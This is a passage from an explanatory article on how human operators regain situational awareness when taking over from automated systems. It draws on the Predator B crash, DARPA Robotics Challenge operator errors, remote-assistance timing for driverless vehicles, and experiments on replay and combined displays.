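|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

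The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle, which was the normal setting for the camera but would stop the engine if the pilot moved to that console. The checklist therefore told the pilot to push that lever forward before switching.

The events of that night ran as follows:

1. Before take-off, there were two console lockups. Maintenance staff swapped the main processor boards between the consoles and the flight went ahead.
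2. At 3:00 a.m., the accident pilot took over in a normal change of shift.
3. The pilot's console locked up. He phoned his instructor, who should have been in the control station but was in a building across the ramp.
4. He switched to the camera console without using the checklist. The lever was in the middle, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.
5. He noticed that the aircraft was losing height, but didn't know why.
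6. He started the lost-link procedure, in which the aircraft flies a preset route alone until the station regains contact. It followed the route, but without an engine it sank below the station's line of sight, and he couldn't restore contact.
7. At about 3:50 a.m., the aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

The displays gave the pilot little help after the switch. On his original console, engine readings appeared on the head-up display and turned red when they fell below normal. The second console left them off the head-up display because a camera operator doesn't need them. Its lower left screen showed engine data, along with several other highlighted warnings in no order of priority. The station used the same tone for every fault, so he could not tell from the sound that the engine had stopped.

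The blank head-up display also made it hard to tell that the second console, unlike the first, had not locked up. The NTSB concluded from recorded data that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly.

Starting the lost-link procedure was in effect a second handover, which returned the aircraft to the automation with its fuel valve closed. The software could fly the route but could not open the valve. Carrigan, Long and colleagues pointed out in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* that the aircraft had also shut down its satellite link to save battery power, which disabled one way of restarting the engine because the automatic ignition needed that link. The aircraft had shut down its transponder to save power too, so air traffic controllers could no longer track it.

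The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist as part of the probable cause, together with the instructor's absence. Carrigan and colleagues called the accident mode confusion. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they explain only why the engine stopped. The pilot knew which console he was using but missed that the function of a lever had changed without anyone touching it, much as the operator in the rescue competition forgot where the camera was pointing. His failure to recover had more to do with missing information, because the aircraft was plainly descending but he had no clear sign of the cause.

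The pilot's inexperience probably contributed to both. He had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours but the Predator B for only 27, and according to the NTSB, the Predator A's console has no condition lever. Carrigan and colleagues found that he had missed 5 of 32 required training events and had no simulator for practising emergencies. He had had little chance to acquire the skill, which is different from the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

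An earlier incident also suggests that the pilot was not solely to blame. In July 2004, the crew of an Altair, a very similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard, switched operating positions and accidentally cut off the fuel, but managed to restart the engine. Two crews made the same mistake with the same kind of controls, so a checklist reminder is probably not enough to prevent it.

After the crash, someone proposed an interlock that would prevent switching between the two consoles while their levers were in different positions. In October 2007, the NTSB still couldn't judge whether it worked because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the design details. Carrigan and colleagues also recommended a warning and a lockout.

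An interlock would have prevented this engine failure without relying on the pilot's memory. But it would have to display the reason it blocked the switch. Otherwise, a pilot with one frozen console might conclude that the second had frozen too, and lose time looking for the wrong fault. An interlock also would not help if the engine stopped for another reason, so the NTSB separately asked for clearer warnings in order of urgency.

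Another Predator B had a console lockup in November 2006, and the pilot ordered it back to the airport. During the landing, a fault in the camera interface changed the view, and the pilot steered the aircraft off the side of the runway. A lever interlock would not have helped, because the pilot had control of the aircraft but was misled by the camera view.

### Operator errors at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

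DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in California in 2015. Each team had an hour to get its robot through eight tasks, including driving a car, getting out of it, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The operators worked remotely, over a link that the organisers restricted for part of the course.

In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own accounts. Each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast, but hurrying did cause problems for their operators.

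Competitors submitted these reports voluntarily, and Atkeson and colleagues were competitors too, on team WPI-CMU. The reports are still fairly credible on this point, because teams had little to gain by inventing their own mistakes. They are less useful for deciding how much the operator was to blame, since a team can describe the same fall as an operator error, a bad interface or a bug.

The second-placed team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), used a humanoid robot called Atlas. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes the robot's two falls on the first day. It first fell while stepping down from a flat cinder block onto a tilted one. Atlas could bend its ankles only so far, so for steep steps the operators had to change the walking settings to make it lean forward and stand taller.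 They didn't realise this step was steep enough to need the change. The trailing ankle reached its limit and the robot fell backwards.

The operators knew about the ankle problem and had a remedy for it, but didn't recognise when to use it. This mistake is closer to a failure of comprehension or projection than to mode confusion. By the 2013 trials, the team's interface already used colours to show when joints were approaching their limits. Such a warning is most useful if it appears before the robot takes a planned step, because there may be no time to change the settings once the robot has shifted its weight.

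After a reset, the robot crossed the blocks with the right settings but then fell on the first stair. IHMC attributed this second fall to rushing, a programming bug and a wobble that the earlier fall may have caused.

IHMC's operators had made a simpler mistake at the 2013 trials. They had the robot squat to turn a valve, then forgot to make it stand up before walking. They knew that squatting strained its knees and that the right one was already unreliable. The knee gave way and the robot fell. It had still been in the posture for the previous task, much as the Predator's lever was in a middle position that was correct for the camera but wrong for the engine.

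By the finals, the team had a co-pilot whose only contact with the robot was through the main operator. The co-pilot kept a checklist based on mistakes from practice and read out reminders during the run, while two other people planned the strategy. The fall on the cinder blocks suggests a limit to this arrangement, because operators can use a checklist to remember to stand the robot up before walking, but can't easily use it to identify which of many steps is too steep.

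The fall of Team MIT's robot involved the software more directly. The robot used a special ankle controller to press the car's throttle with its foot. The automated sequence for getting out of the car lacked a step to turn this controller off, so the ankle ended up in the wrong position when the foot left the pedal. The operators noticed and tried to correct the position manually, but the robot fell as it tried to stand.

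The team had practised driving and getting out of the car many times, but lacked the space to practise one straight after the other, so it had never tested the transition between them. Before the second day, the team added the missing step, and the robot got out of the car without trouble.

This case involved both a bug and a failed rescue, so calling it simply an operator error would be misleading. A reactive function was still running after the task that needed it had finished. The operators realized something was wrong, but they had to correct the posture of a robot that could easily lose its balance.

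The reports also show what operators wanted when something went wrong. Across the teams, they wanted to be able to switch quickly between five kinds of command:

- the speed or change in position of individual joints
- the speed or movement of a hand or foot through space
- a target for a hand or foot, such as a grasp or foothold
- settings for a task, such as its speed
- the choice of a task, or part of one.

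Having all five kinds of command lets an operator take over only as much as the problem requires. If a grasp is slightly off, the operator can move the target and let the software calculate the joint movements. But each kind of command also adds another way to forget a setting or misjudge what the software is still doing.

Atkeson and colleagues also argued for interfaces with as few choices as possible, suggesting that the best might be "a large green go button and a much larger red STOP button". A team could try to combine a simple interface with detailed controls by hiding those controls until something fails. Operators would then use them mainly in emergencies and could lose their skill with them, as Bainbridge warned.

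Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, compared the teams' control methods with their results. No single feature explained success, but better performance was associated with a combination that included balancing what the operator and the robot could each do, and offering several views that merged data from different sensors.

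The finals are weak evidence about the out-of-the-loop problem. Operators approved plans, marked objects on camera images and adjusted footsteps throughout the run, so they rarely just watched for long. They had also practised for months. Their errors show that skilled people who are closely involved with a robot can still misjudge its state, especially under time pressure or when moving from one task to the next.

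### Takeovers that worked

People write in much more detail about takeovers that end in a crash than about those that go well, so the three cases can't show how often takeovers fail. The same records do include some successes.

Before 1997, cosmonauts had used Toru to dock Progress craft, taking over within 200 metres. Those dockings show that a crew could steer a cargo craft by camera. But the cosmonauts flew only the end of the approach by hand, so their success is not evidence that a crew could safely do it from 6 kilometres without radar. In March 1997, Tsibliyev had no video, but he abandoned the docking and used the windows to avoid a collision.

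The Coast Guard crew's restart in 2004 shows that an aircraft could survive an accidental fuel cutoff. The logbook at the Nogales station listed nine console lockups in the three months before the crash, none of which had caused an accident. At least two happened on the ground, so the count doesn't show how often pilots switched consoles correctly in flight. But it helps explain why people had come to treat lockups as routine and restarted the system without finding the cause.

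At the robotics finals, three teams eventually completed all eight tasks, according to Scientific American: KAIST in 44 minutes 28 seconds, IHMC in 50 minutes 26 seconds and Tartan Rescue in 55 minutes 15 seconds. All three were among the six teams with major operator errors, so an error did not necessarily ruin a team's chances. But each team had two runs and could fix its mistakes overnight, whereas a crew in orbit or a pilot with a stopped engine has only one attempt. IHMC chose to go more slowly on the second day.

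IHMC also reported that it succeeded at each task in more than four out of five attempts, in the laboratory and in practice at the site. The chance of completing a long course without a failure is much lower. If a team had exactly an 80% chance of success on each of eight independent tasks, it would complete all of them only about 17% of the time. At 90%, it would do so about 43% of the time. These figures describe whole tasks, including robot faults, so the success rate for takeovers alone could be quite different.

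MIT recorded four operator interruptions of the automatic sequence in two days. One was the failed attempt to correct the ankle. The fall from the car damaged the robot's right arm, so the operators had to open the door partly by teleoperation. Opening it took almost four minutes longer than on the second day. On the second day, they paused the drilling task to let an overheated wrist cool, and later ran out of time to finish the task.

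The last interruption went well. An operator saw the robot's foot clip one of the cinder blocks it was crossing and told it to take a recovery step, which steadied it. The operator then chose the next two footsteps by hand and restarted the automatic sequence. Another team's robot could stop by itself when it detected that it was losing its balance, which also gave the operator time to step in. Tsibliyev had no such pause, because the cargo craft kept moving toward Mir while he worked out its speed.

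## How long does it take to regain awareness, and how is it measured?

Researchers usually report takeover time as a single number, the seconds between the robot's call for help and the operator's response. This number doesn't distinguish between delays that can have very different causes. One operator may not have heard the call, while another may have looked at the right screen immediately but been unable to tell why the robot had called. A louder tone would not help the second operator.

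Dividing the time into stages shows how long each part takes. Suppose a hospital delivery robot is driving itself down a corridor while its operator does paperwork. The robot detects something ahead that its software can't identify, so it alerts the operator and keeps moving. The times below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the operator does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the call and looks up | 1.5 s |
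| Orienting | Finds out which robot is calling, where it is and which way its camera faces | 4.0 s |
| Diagnosing | Works out that a low trolley is standing across the robot's path | 4.0 s |
| Deciding | Chooses to steer round it on the left | 2.0 s |
| Acting | Takes the controls and steers until the path is clear | 2.0 s |
| Total | | 13.5 s |

Real takeovers are less orderly. An operator who has decided to go left may see a door opening there and have to think again.

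### A budget of 12 seconds

The robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second and is 6 metres from the trolley when it calls. The time budget is the distance divided by the speed:

6 / 0.5 = 12 seconds.

The operator needs 13.5 seconds, so the robot hits the trolley 1.5 seconds too early. A designer could change that in three ways.

| Change | Time budget | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 s | −1.5 s |
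| Robot calls from 8 metres away | 16 s | 2.5 s |
| Robot slows to 0.4 metres per second when it calls | 15 s | 1.5 s |
| Robot goes into a safe hold when it calls | No deadline from the trolley | Not applicable |

An earlier warning works if it comes at least 6.75 metres from the trolley. But sensors usually reveal less from further away, so the robot would call about more objects that turn out to be harmless. Slowing to below about 0.44 metres per second also works, but every unnecessary call then delays the delivery. A safe hold removes the deadline, though it doesn't make the operator faster. It may also create a new deadline, for instance if someone needs to push a bed past the stopped robot. Some machines, such as fixed-wing aircraft, can't stop.

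The time allowed for a takeover has to exceed the average by more than a small margin, because operators vary. If their times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 13.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, about 31% of takeovers will miss a 15-second deadline and about 20% will miss a 16-second one. For 95% to succeed, the deadline has to be about 18.4 seconds, which means calling the operator from 9.2 metres away. Even 18.4 seconds may be too short, because real times often have a long tail of slow responses.

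The operator can also stop the robot before understanding the problem. Based on the times in the table, noticing the call and pressing a stop button would take about 3.5 seconds. The operator would still have to go through the other stages, but would then have plenty of time for them.

### A response is not the same as understanding

Studies often measure the time until a person first touches the controls. But the operator in the corridor could grab the joystick after three seconds, out of habit, and still not know which way the camera faces. After a driver takes over a car, their gaze can take 15 seconds or more to return to its normal pattern, long after their hands are back on the wheel.

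A remote operator can also complete every stage and still be wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without crashing.

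The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March 2026, so it isn't clear whether the agent misread the scene or had a poor view of it. Either way, a study that measured only response times would have counted the answer as a success.

### Measured times for remote operators

*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) timed remote drivers who were actually doing something else. They supervised a 40-tonne electric truck, with a safety driver on board, on a delivery route to Nissan's factory in north-east England. At some points the truck required a "go" or "no go" decision, and at others it could stop and hand over the driving. The remote drivers either watched the truck continuously or read from a tablet until they had to respond.

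| Average time from the request | Watching | Reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First movement or spoken response | 2.9 s | 8.2 s | +5.3 s |
| Decision, or start of remote driving | 6.1 s | 10.3 s | +4.2 s |
| Gap between the two | 3.2 s | 2.1 s | −1.1 s |

The whole delay came before the first response, and part of it was the time that people who had been reading took to put the tablet down. Once they had responded, they decided slightly faster than those who had been watching. They may have looked over the screens before they moved, and so already done some of the orienting and diagnosing, or they may have felt late and hurried the decision. The measurements covered speed and gaze but not whether the decisions were right, so they can't separate these explanations.

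Eye-tracking data showed that people in the reading condition looked at the monitors some of the time, so someone who had paid no attention to the truck might have taken longer. Few trained remote drivers were available for the trial, so the averages are only a rough guide.

An operator may instead be busy with another vehicle. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide simulated driverless cars through roadworks. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. The cars started at about 120 kilometres per hour with 200 metres of planned path, which lasts six seconds at that speed. A car that ran out of path stopped and held up the traffic behind it.

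Stopped cars waited longer for attention as the number of requests rose. Participants left more requests unfinished, especially when they had to draw each path by hand, and their average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale. Waits were shortest when participants chose from paths the software suggested. The waiting time includes both the time a request spent in the queue and the time the participant spent catching up, so it doesn't show how long people took to understand each car's situation. The participants were also beginners, and the simulation had no network delay.

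Companies that run driverless vehicles publish much less precise figures. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote operators. Waymo replied that the average time between a car's request and the agent's advice was "a matter of seconds", including network delay and the agent's review time. That could mean 3 seconds or 30, and an average doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. The car also resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent responds, as one would expect if the system sends them early.

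Waymo's agents do not watch particular cars between requests. They take the next request from a shared pool, so they have to build an understanding of the situation from nothing each time. Safety therefore depends mostly on what the vehicle does while it waits. Aurora (2026) told the senator that if nobody responds, its trucks make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its operators drive a car directly as a last resort, but they have to start from a standstill and can't exceed 10 miles per hour.

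All these figures are for road vehicles. The operator of a pavement delivery robot that can stop almost anywhere has more time to regain awareness, while the operator of a drone in flight may have much less.

### Why a remote operator differs from a driver in the car

There are far more in-car studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been doing a mentally demanding task. A short takeover time may therefore mean that the driver felt rushed. A UK report, *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds and notes that people handle basic perception quickly but need longer for more complex activities.

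A remote operator should have more than 2.72 seconds. A driver in the car knows which vehicle needs help and roughly where it is, and can feel it brake or hear a horn. A remote operator may not know which city the car is in until the request opens. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) points out that remote operators can neither perceive the traffic directly nor react to it immediately, because the video and commands travel over a network. It also cites earlier work in which remote observers using video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

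Network delay is short compared with the time people need to respond. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that companies' average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and that no federal standard sets a limit. Even a round trip of 0.6 seconds is a small part of the 8.2 seconds that distracted truck drivers took to respond. Delay matters more after the takeover, when the operator steers by an old picture. At 10 miles per hour, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

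Some operators also have to reach the controls first. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* notes that earlier estimates of around 20 seconds or more assumed that somebody was in the control room. On a highly automated ship, the crew may be elsewhere on board with no duty to monitor anything. Their takeover time then includes the walk to the controls, which better displays can't shorten.

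### How long can the operator leave a robot alone?

The need for a takeover depends partly on how well the robot performs without attention. Neglect tolerance describes how its performance falls after the operator turns to something else. A teleoperated robot becomes useless almost at once because it has no commands to follow. A robot told to turn left at the next junction does well until it has made the turn. A fully autonomous robot's performance may hardly fall, although a person driving it carefully might get better results.

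The neglect time is how long performance stays above an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it to estimate the share of an operator's attention that one robot takes up:

attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).

Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of instructions. Its attention demand is 15 / 75, or 20%, so in theory one person could manage five such robots, a number called the fan-out. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect tolerance similarly to work out how an operator could spend free time on other tasks or robots.

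If the operator needs 10 seconds to orient and diagnose before giving the 15 seconds of instructions, the attention demand rises to 25 / 85, or 29%, and the fan-out drops to 3.4. The operator also has to start returning after 50 seconds instead of 60, to finish catching up before the robot's performance becomes unacceptable. Catching up can take much of an operator's time even with one robot. *LASSOing HRI*, by Drury, Keyes and Yanco, cites an earlier finding that search-and-rescue operators spent an average of 30% of their time doing nothing except gaining or regaining awareness.

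Fan-out is best treated as an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that robots take turns needing attention and that the operator knows the neglect time. In Colley and colleagues' experiment, the robots all called at once. An operator who thinks a robot can be left alone for two minutes, when it can be left for only one, will return late.

Neglect tolerance also measures the robot's performance, not the operator's understanding. The arm in the equipment bay worked for twenty minutes without help, so by this measure the operator had no reason to check it sooner, but during that time the operator lost track of what it was doing. A more reliable robot needs attention less often, but its operator may need to check it more often than its work requires in order to stay ready to take over.

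### What each measure misses

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot presses "manual" after three seconds, believing that the camera faces forward when it actually faces left. Four common measures of awareness would each give a different impression of this takeover.

| Measure | Likely result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze probe after five seconds | Wrong answer about the camera | Whether the operator would have noticed by eight seconds |
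| Question during the task | Operator checks the screen and answers correctly | That the operator wouldn't have checked without the question |
| Self-rating afterwards | High, if nothing went wrong | A mistake the operator never discovered |
| Time to first input | Fast | Any misunderstanding at all |

A freeze probe such as SAGAT is the most direct test of what someone knows. Smith and colleagues asked, for example, whether a pump was switched on, whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, and whether the tank would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds. But awareness changes quickly during a takeover, and each freeze measures one moment and interrupts the rest of the takeover, so researchers have to freeze many takeovers at different points and combine the answers to see how fast awareness returns. They can't do this with a real robot that is still moving.

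The Situation Present Assessment Method, developed by Francis Durso and colleagues, avoids the freeze because the experimenter asks questions while the work continues. The displays stay on, and the experimenter times the answers. Operators get credit for finding a fact quickly, which is reasonable when they have a screen to consult. But the questions take attention away from the takeover and can alert operators to something they have overlooked. For example, Team B's operator would probably have straightened his camera if somebody had asked him where it was pointing.

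Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt anything. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Wang and colleagues used, combines three ratings:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply),

where demand is how much attention the situation requires and supply is how much the person has available. If understanding and supply both stay at 5 while demand rises from 2 to 6, the score falls from 8 to 4, although the person understands just as much as before. A stressful takeover can therefore look like a loss of awareness. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of ratings by licensed control-room operators in which demand and supply grouped with measures of workload, while understanding stood apart. They recommend examining the three ratings separately. In their own experiment, people monitoring a drone scored lower than people monitoring a car because they found it more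 demanding and also felt they understood less.

Behavioural measures include response times, gaze, collisions and what people say. Drury and colleagues had eight people with search-and-rescue experience think aloud while they drove robots through a test arena. The researchers classified each remark by whether it showed good or poor awareness of the robot's location, activities, surroundings or status, or of the overall mission. They used video and maps to check what had happened. One driver said, "C'mon, I know I can fit through that hole," without realising that the robot was in safe mode and wouldn't go through. With both interfaces tested, remarks about the robot's status showed poor awareness more often than good.

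This method can reveal why an operator is stuck, which a response time can't. But the team recorded 192 remarks in sixteen runs of up to 25 minutes, or about one every two minutes, so most takeovers would be over before the operator said anything useful. People under pressure may also stop talking altogether. In a more practical test, the team asked each driver after the search to return to a place the robot had already visited, without having told them beforehand to remember the way. A similar test after a takeover could show what the operator had understood without asking about it.

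Researchers don't agree on how to divide up what the operator should know. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, developed a set of questions for people watching driving videos. The answers fell into four groups: spatial and environmental awareness, anticipated hazards, driving actions, and other road users. Most of these groups are topics, and only anticipated hazards closely resembles one of Endsley's three levels. A single awareness score could hide that an operator knows the road layout well but has missed a cyclist.

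### Does "lost awareness" explain anything?

Some critics doubt that situation awareness explains failures. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), John Flach warned against a circular argument in which an investigator infers from an operator's bad response that the operator lost awareness, then explains the response by the loss of awareness. Flach thought the term was useful for describing a set of problems, but objected to treating situation awareness as their cause.

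In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued more broadly that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" replace one label with another without breaking the problem into more specific parts, which makes the explanations hard to disprove. Accident investigations are especially vulnerable to this because an investigator knows afterwards which fact mattered and can nearly always say that the operator was unaware of it.

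Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept in 2008, replying that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance by comparing what an operator believes with the true state of the system. An operator can understand a situation and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and succeed by luck. They also pointed to many experiments that had tested predictions about awareness. Endsley similarly argued in 2015 that objective measures such as SAGAT avoid the circularity because they don't infer awareness from the outcome.

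That reply is good for experiments such as Endsley and Kiris's, which tested people's understanding as well as timing their decisions, but much weaker for studies that work backwards from mistakes, as Scholtz and colleagues did with the RoboCup incidents. In such studies, naming the missing fact is more informative. An investigator can check a statement such as "The pilot did not know that the fuel valve was closed" and use it to help work out what the display should have shown.

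Measuring awareness separately also doesn't prove that it causes good takeovers. Fatigue, for example, might make an operator both answer questions badly and steer badly. A stronger test would be to give some operators better information before a takeover, check that it improved their understanding, and then see whether they also made better decisions.

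## Which displays help an operator catch up fastest?

To test whether a display improves takeovers, an experiment has to vary what operators see when they return, then check what they understand and what they do next. A 2006 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University did most of this. After a robot asked for help, participants returned from another task and had to work out what had gone wrong, but they didn't have to fix it. In most other tests of robot displays, people were at the controls the whole time.

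### Replaying the last few seconds

In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues used three robots to build a square frame from four beams and four connectors. A crane held each connector still while another robot pushed a beam into it, and a third robot carried the cameras. The connectors stood on casters to roughly imitate conditions in space, so they could roll away if nothing braced them.

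One person supervising several such teams can't watch them all. The software therefore kept a running record of the last few seconds and played it back when a robot asked for help. The experiment tested how much to play back and which views to include. It compared four sets of displays:

- video from the camera robot
- the same video with a synthesised drawing of the beam and connector, seen from above and from the front of the beam
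- the same video with two more camera views, one looking down from the crane and one from outside the workspace
- all three camera views and the drawing.

Each set came with a still image (a replay of 0 seconds) or a replay of 5, 10 or 20 seconds, which made 16 combinations. The 32 participants each tried four combinations six times each, so every combination got about 48 trials from eight people.

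Participants first saw one example of each of seven kinds of docking failure. Between trials they played a video game, which stood in for an operator's other work. In each trial, they watched the replay and then chose the kind of failure from a list. They couldn't answer until the replay ended, and the recorded time included the replay.

People were fastest with 5 to 10 seconds of replay and a single camera view, with or without the drawing, and most accurate with three camera views. The best replay length for accuracy was 10 seconds according to the abstract of the conference paper, *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues, 2006), but 20 seconds according to the journal paper. However, the journal paper did not report a significant difference in accuracy between the two lengths, and people were significantly slower with 20 seconds. Ten seconds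 therefore looks like a good default for this task.

The still image led to slower answers than a clip of 5 or 10 seconds, even though people could respond to it immediately. If a clip lasts *L* seconds and the person takes another *d* seconds to decide, the total time is

*T* = *L* + *d*.

A 10-second clip beats a still image only if it shortens the decision by more than 10 seconds. Seeing the robots move evidently saved people a lot of effort in working out what had happened. A still image of a beam beside a connector might look the same whether the beam missed or went in and slipped out again.

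The same formula makes the 20-second clip look less bad. Its total time was longer than the 10-second clip's, which means only that the extra 10 seconds of video saved less than 10 seconds of thought. A button to end the clip early might have removed much of the difference.

Adding two camera views slowed people down, but adding the drawing did not significantly slow them down or improve their accuracy. Sellner and colleagues believed that people need time to interpret and merge several raw videos and that the drawing spared them some of that work, though they had no direct proof.

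Whether to use the quick display or the fuller one depends on how much time a wrong diagnosis wastes. Suppose, for illustration, that the quick one takes 15 seconds and people get 70% of faults right, while the fuller one takes 25 seconds and they get 85% right. If a wrong diagnosis wastes *C* seconds, the average times are 15 + 0.30*C* and 25 + 0.15*C*, so the fuller display is faster on average once *C* exceeds about 67 seconds. A wrong guess about a stuck battery could easily waste that long, because the arm would attempt the wrong remedy before anyone noticed. Sellner and colleagues pointed out that they had timed only the diagnosis, and that mistakes could matter more than their results indicate.

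Participants chose from a list of seven known faults, which is easier than diagnosing a new one. They had also learned the faults from 20-second clips with every view showing, which may have favoured the fuller displays. Sellner and colleagues expected experts to gain less from longer clips. A short replay helps only if it includes the cause of the fault. If a bolt in the equipment bay went in crooked in the ninth minute of a twenty-minute run, a clip of the last 10 seconds would show the consequence at best.

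### Putting the map and the video in one picture

Extra camera views may have slowed people because they had to work out how the views fitted together. Software can do some of that work by drawing everything in one scene. *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) compared a 3-D display of this kind with a conventional screen that had separate windows. The 3-D display laid the robot's map on the floor of the scene and raised the obstacles into blocks. A model of the robot showed its position and heading, and the video appeared on a panel that turned with the camera. The operator saw the scene from above and behind the robot.

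| Task | Participants | Separate windows | Combined display | Reduction in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a route, simulated robot | 32 | 249 s | 212 s | 87% |
| Follow a route, real robot | 8 | 553 s | 270 s | 93% |
| Explore a room, simulated robot | 60 | 272 s | 178 s | 66% |
| Search side corridors with a movable camera, simulated robot | 88 | 250 s | 157 s | 91% |

The times for exploring a room include only people who finished. With separate windows, 17 of 30 people drove into a wall and couldn't get out, compared with 9 of 30 with the combined display. The combined display therefore probably helped more than the times indicate. It also reduced workload in the route-following experiment.

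The movable-camera result is relevant to the rescue competitor who drove for several minutes with his camera turned to the side. With separate windows, people typically stopped at each junction, turned the camera to look down the side corridor, re-centred it and drove on. With the combined display, they usually kept moving and didn't always re-centre the camera. The angle of the panel showed where the camera was pointing, so forgetting to re-centre it was less of a problem.

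Another of the experiments supports the idea that separate views compete for attention. In a simulated maze, people using separate windows were faster with the map alone than with the map and video together, but adding video did not slow people using the combined display. In a real building, people did best with map and video in the combined display. In a final experiment, 18 people searched a real building for hidden objects. The choice of display made no significant difference to their total time or the number of objects they found, though the combined display cut the average time to identify an object from 44.5 to 40.0 seconds. Combining the views seems to help much more with driving the robot than with searching for objects.

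Drury and colleagues got a less favourable result for a map-centred screen much like the combined display. They classified remarks from eight rescue-trained drivers who had used two robots. One robot had the map-centred screen, which showed a model of the robot in a 3-D map and a video panel that swung with the camera. The other had a video-centred screen, with a large front view, a smaller rear view and distance warnings around the picture.

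| Awareness of | Good, map-centred | Good, video-centred | Poor, map-centred | Poor, video-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 6% | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| Surroundings | 12% | 29% | 21% | 24% |
| Location | 15% | 14% | 18% | 14% |
| Status | 2% | 1% | 6% | 10% |

The percentages are rounded shares of all the remarks people made with each screen. The only significant difference was for activities, where the video-centred screen did better. People could tell whether the robot was moving by watching the scene go past, which is harder with a small model on a map. Drury and colleagues also concluded that the map-centred screen was better for location and status. The conclusion about status isn't convincing, because the difference was only two good remarks against one, and six poor remarks against nine.

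The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the layout. The robot with the video-centred screen had lights and a second camera, while the blocks on the map-centred screen sometimes covered the video. When the camera turned, the video panel appeared at such a slant that one driver kept wanting to tilt his head. Nielsen and colleagues placed the viewpoint lower and further back in their movable-camera experiment, partly to reduce this slant. Design flaws like these can evidently remove much of a combined display's advantage.

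Both teams tested people who drove continuously and could build up knowledge as they went. A returning operator has no such knowledge, so a picture that shows the robot's pose and camera angle at once could help even more. But neither experiment tested this, and the operator may also need information that a map doesn't show, such as which steps the robot has completed.

More recent work on remote assistance for driverless vehicles also suggests that no single view is always best. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) had 37 participants assist a simulated vehicle at a busy junction, using views from the driver's position, from above and behind the vehicle, and from directly overhead. The perspective affected how long participants took to decide, but the most suitable one depended on the scenario. Boxes drawn around other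 road users compensated for poor visibility in fog. In an earlier experiment, the team outlined only the road users that mattered to the manoeuvre, to avoid clutter.

### Summaries of what happened

Replaying a long absence at normal speed takes too long, and speeding up the replay may not help. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) asked 35 people to monitor about 50 aircraft on a simulated map and report important changes, such as an unknown aircraft turning toward their ship. Five times in each 15-minute session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

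Some participants could then replay the interruption at 20 times normal speed, so two minutes passed in six seconds. Others had an event log, a table that gave the time, the aircraft and a short description for each important change. Selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map. A third group had no aid.

People with the log took 10 seconds on average to report each change that happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds for people with no aid and 32 seconds for people with the replay. People with the log also missed no changes and rated their workload lowest. People with the replay reported only about half the changes.

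They still used it about 30 times a session, even though each session had only five interruptions. Watching events unfold probably felt more useful than it was, so operators' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a display.

In another version, red triangles marked the aircraft that had changed but did not show how. People missed few changes but made more errors than with any other aid, because they often had to guess what the change was. An alert such as "something happened to the gripper" could cause the same problem.

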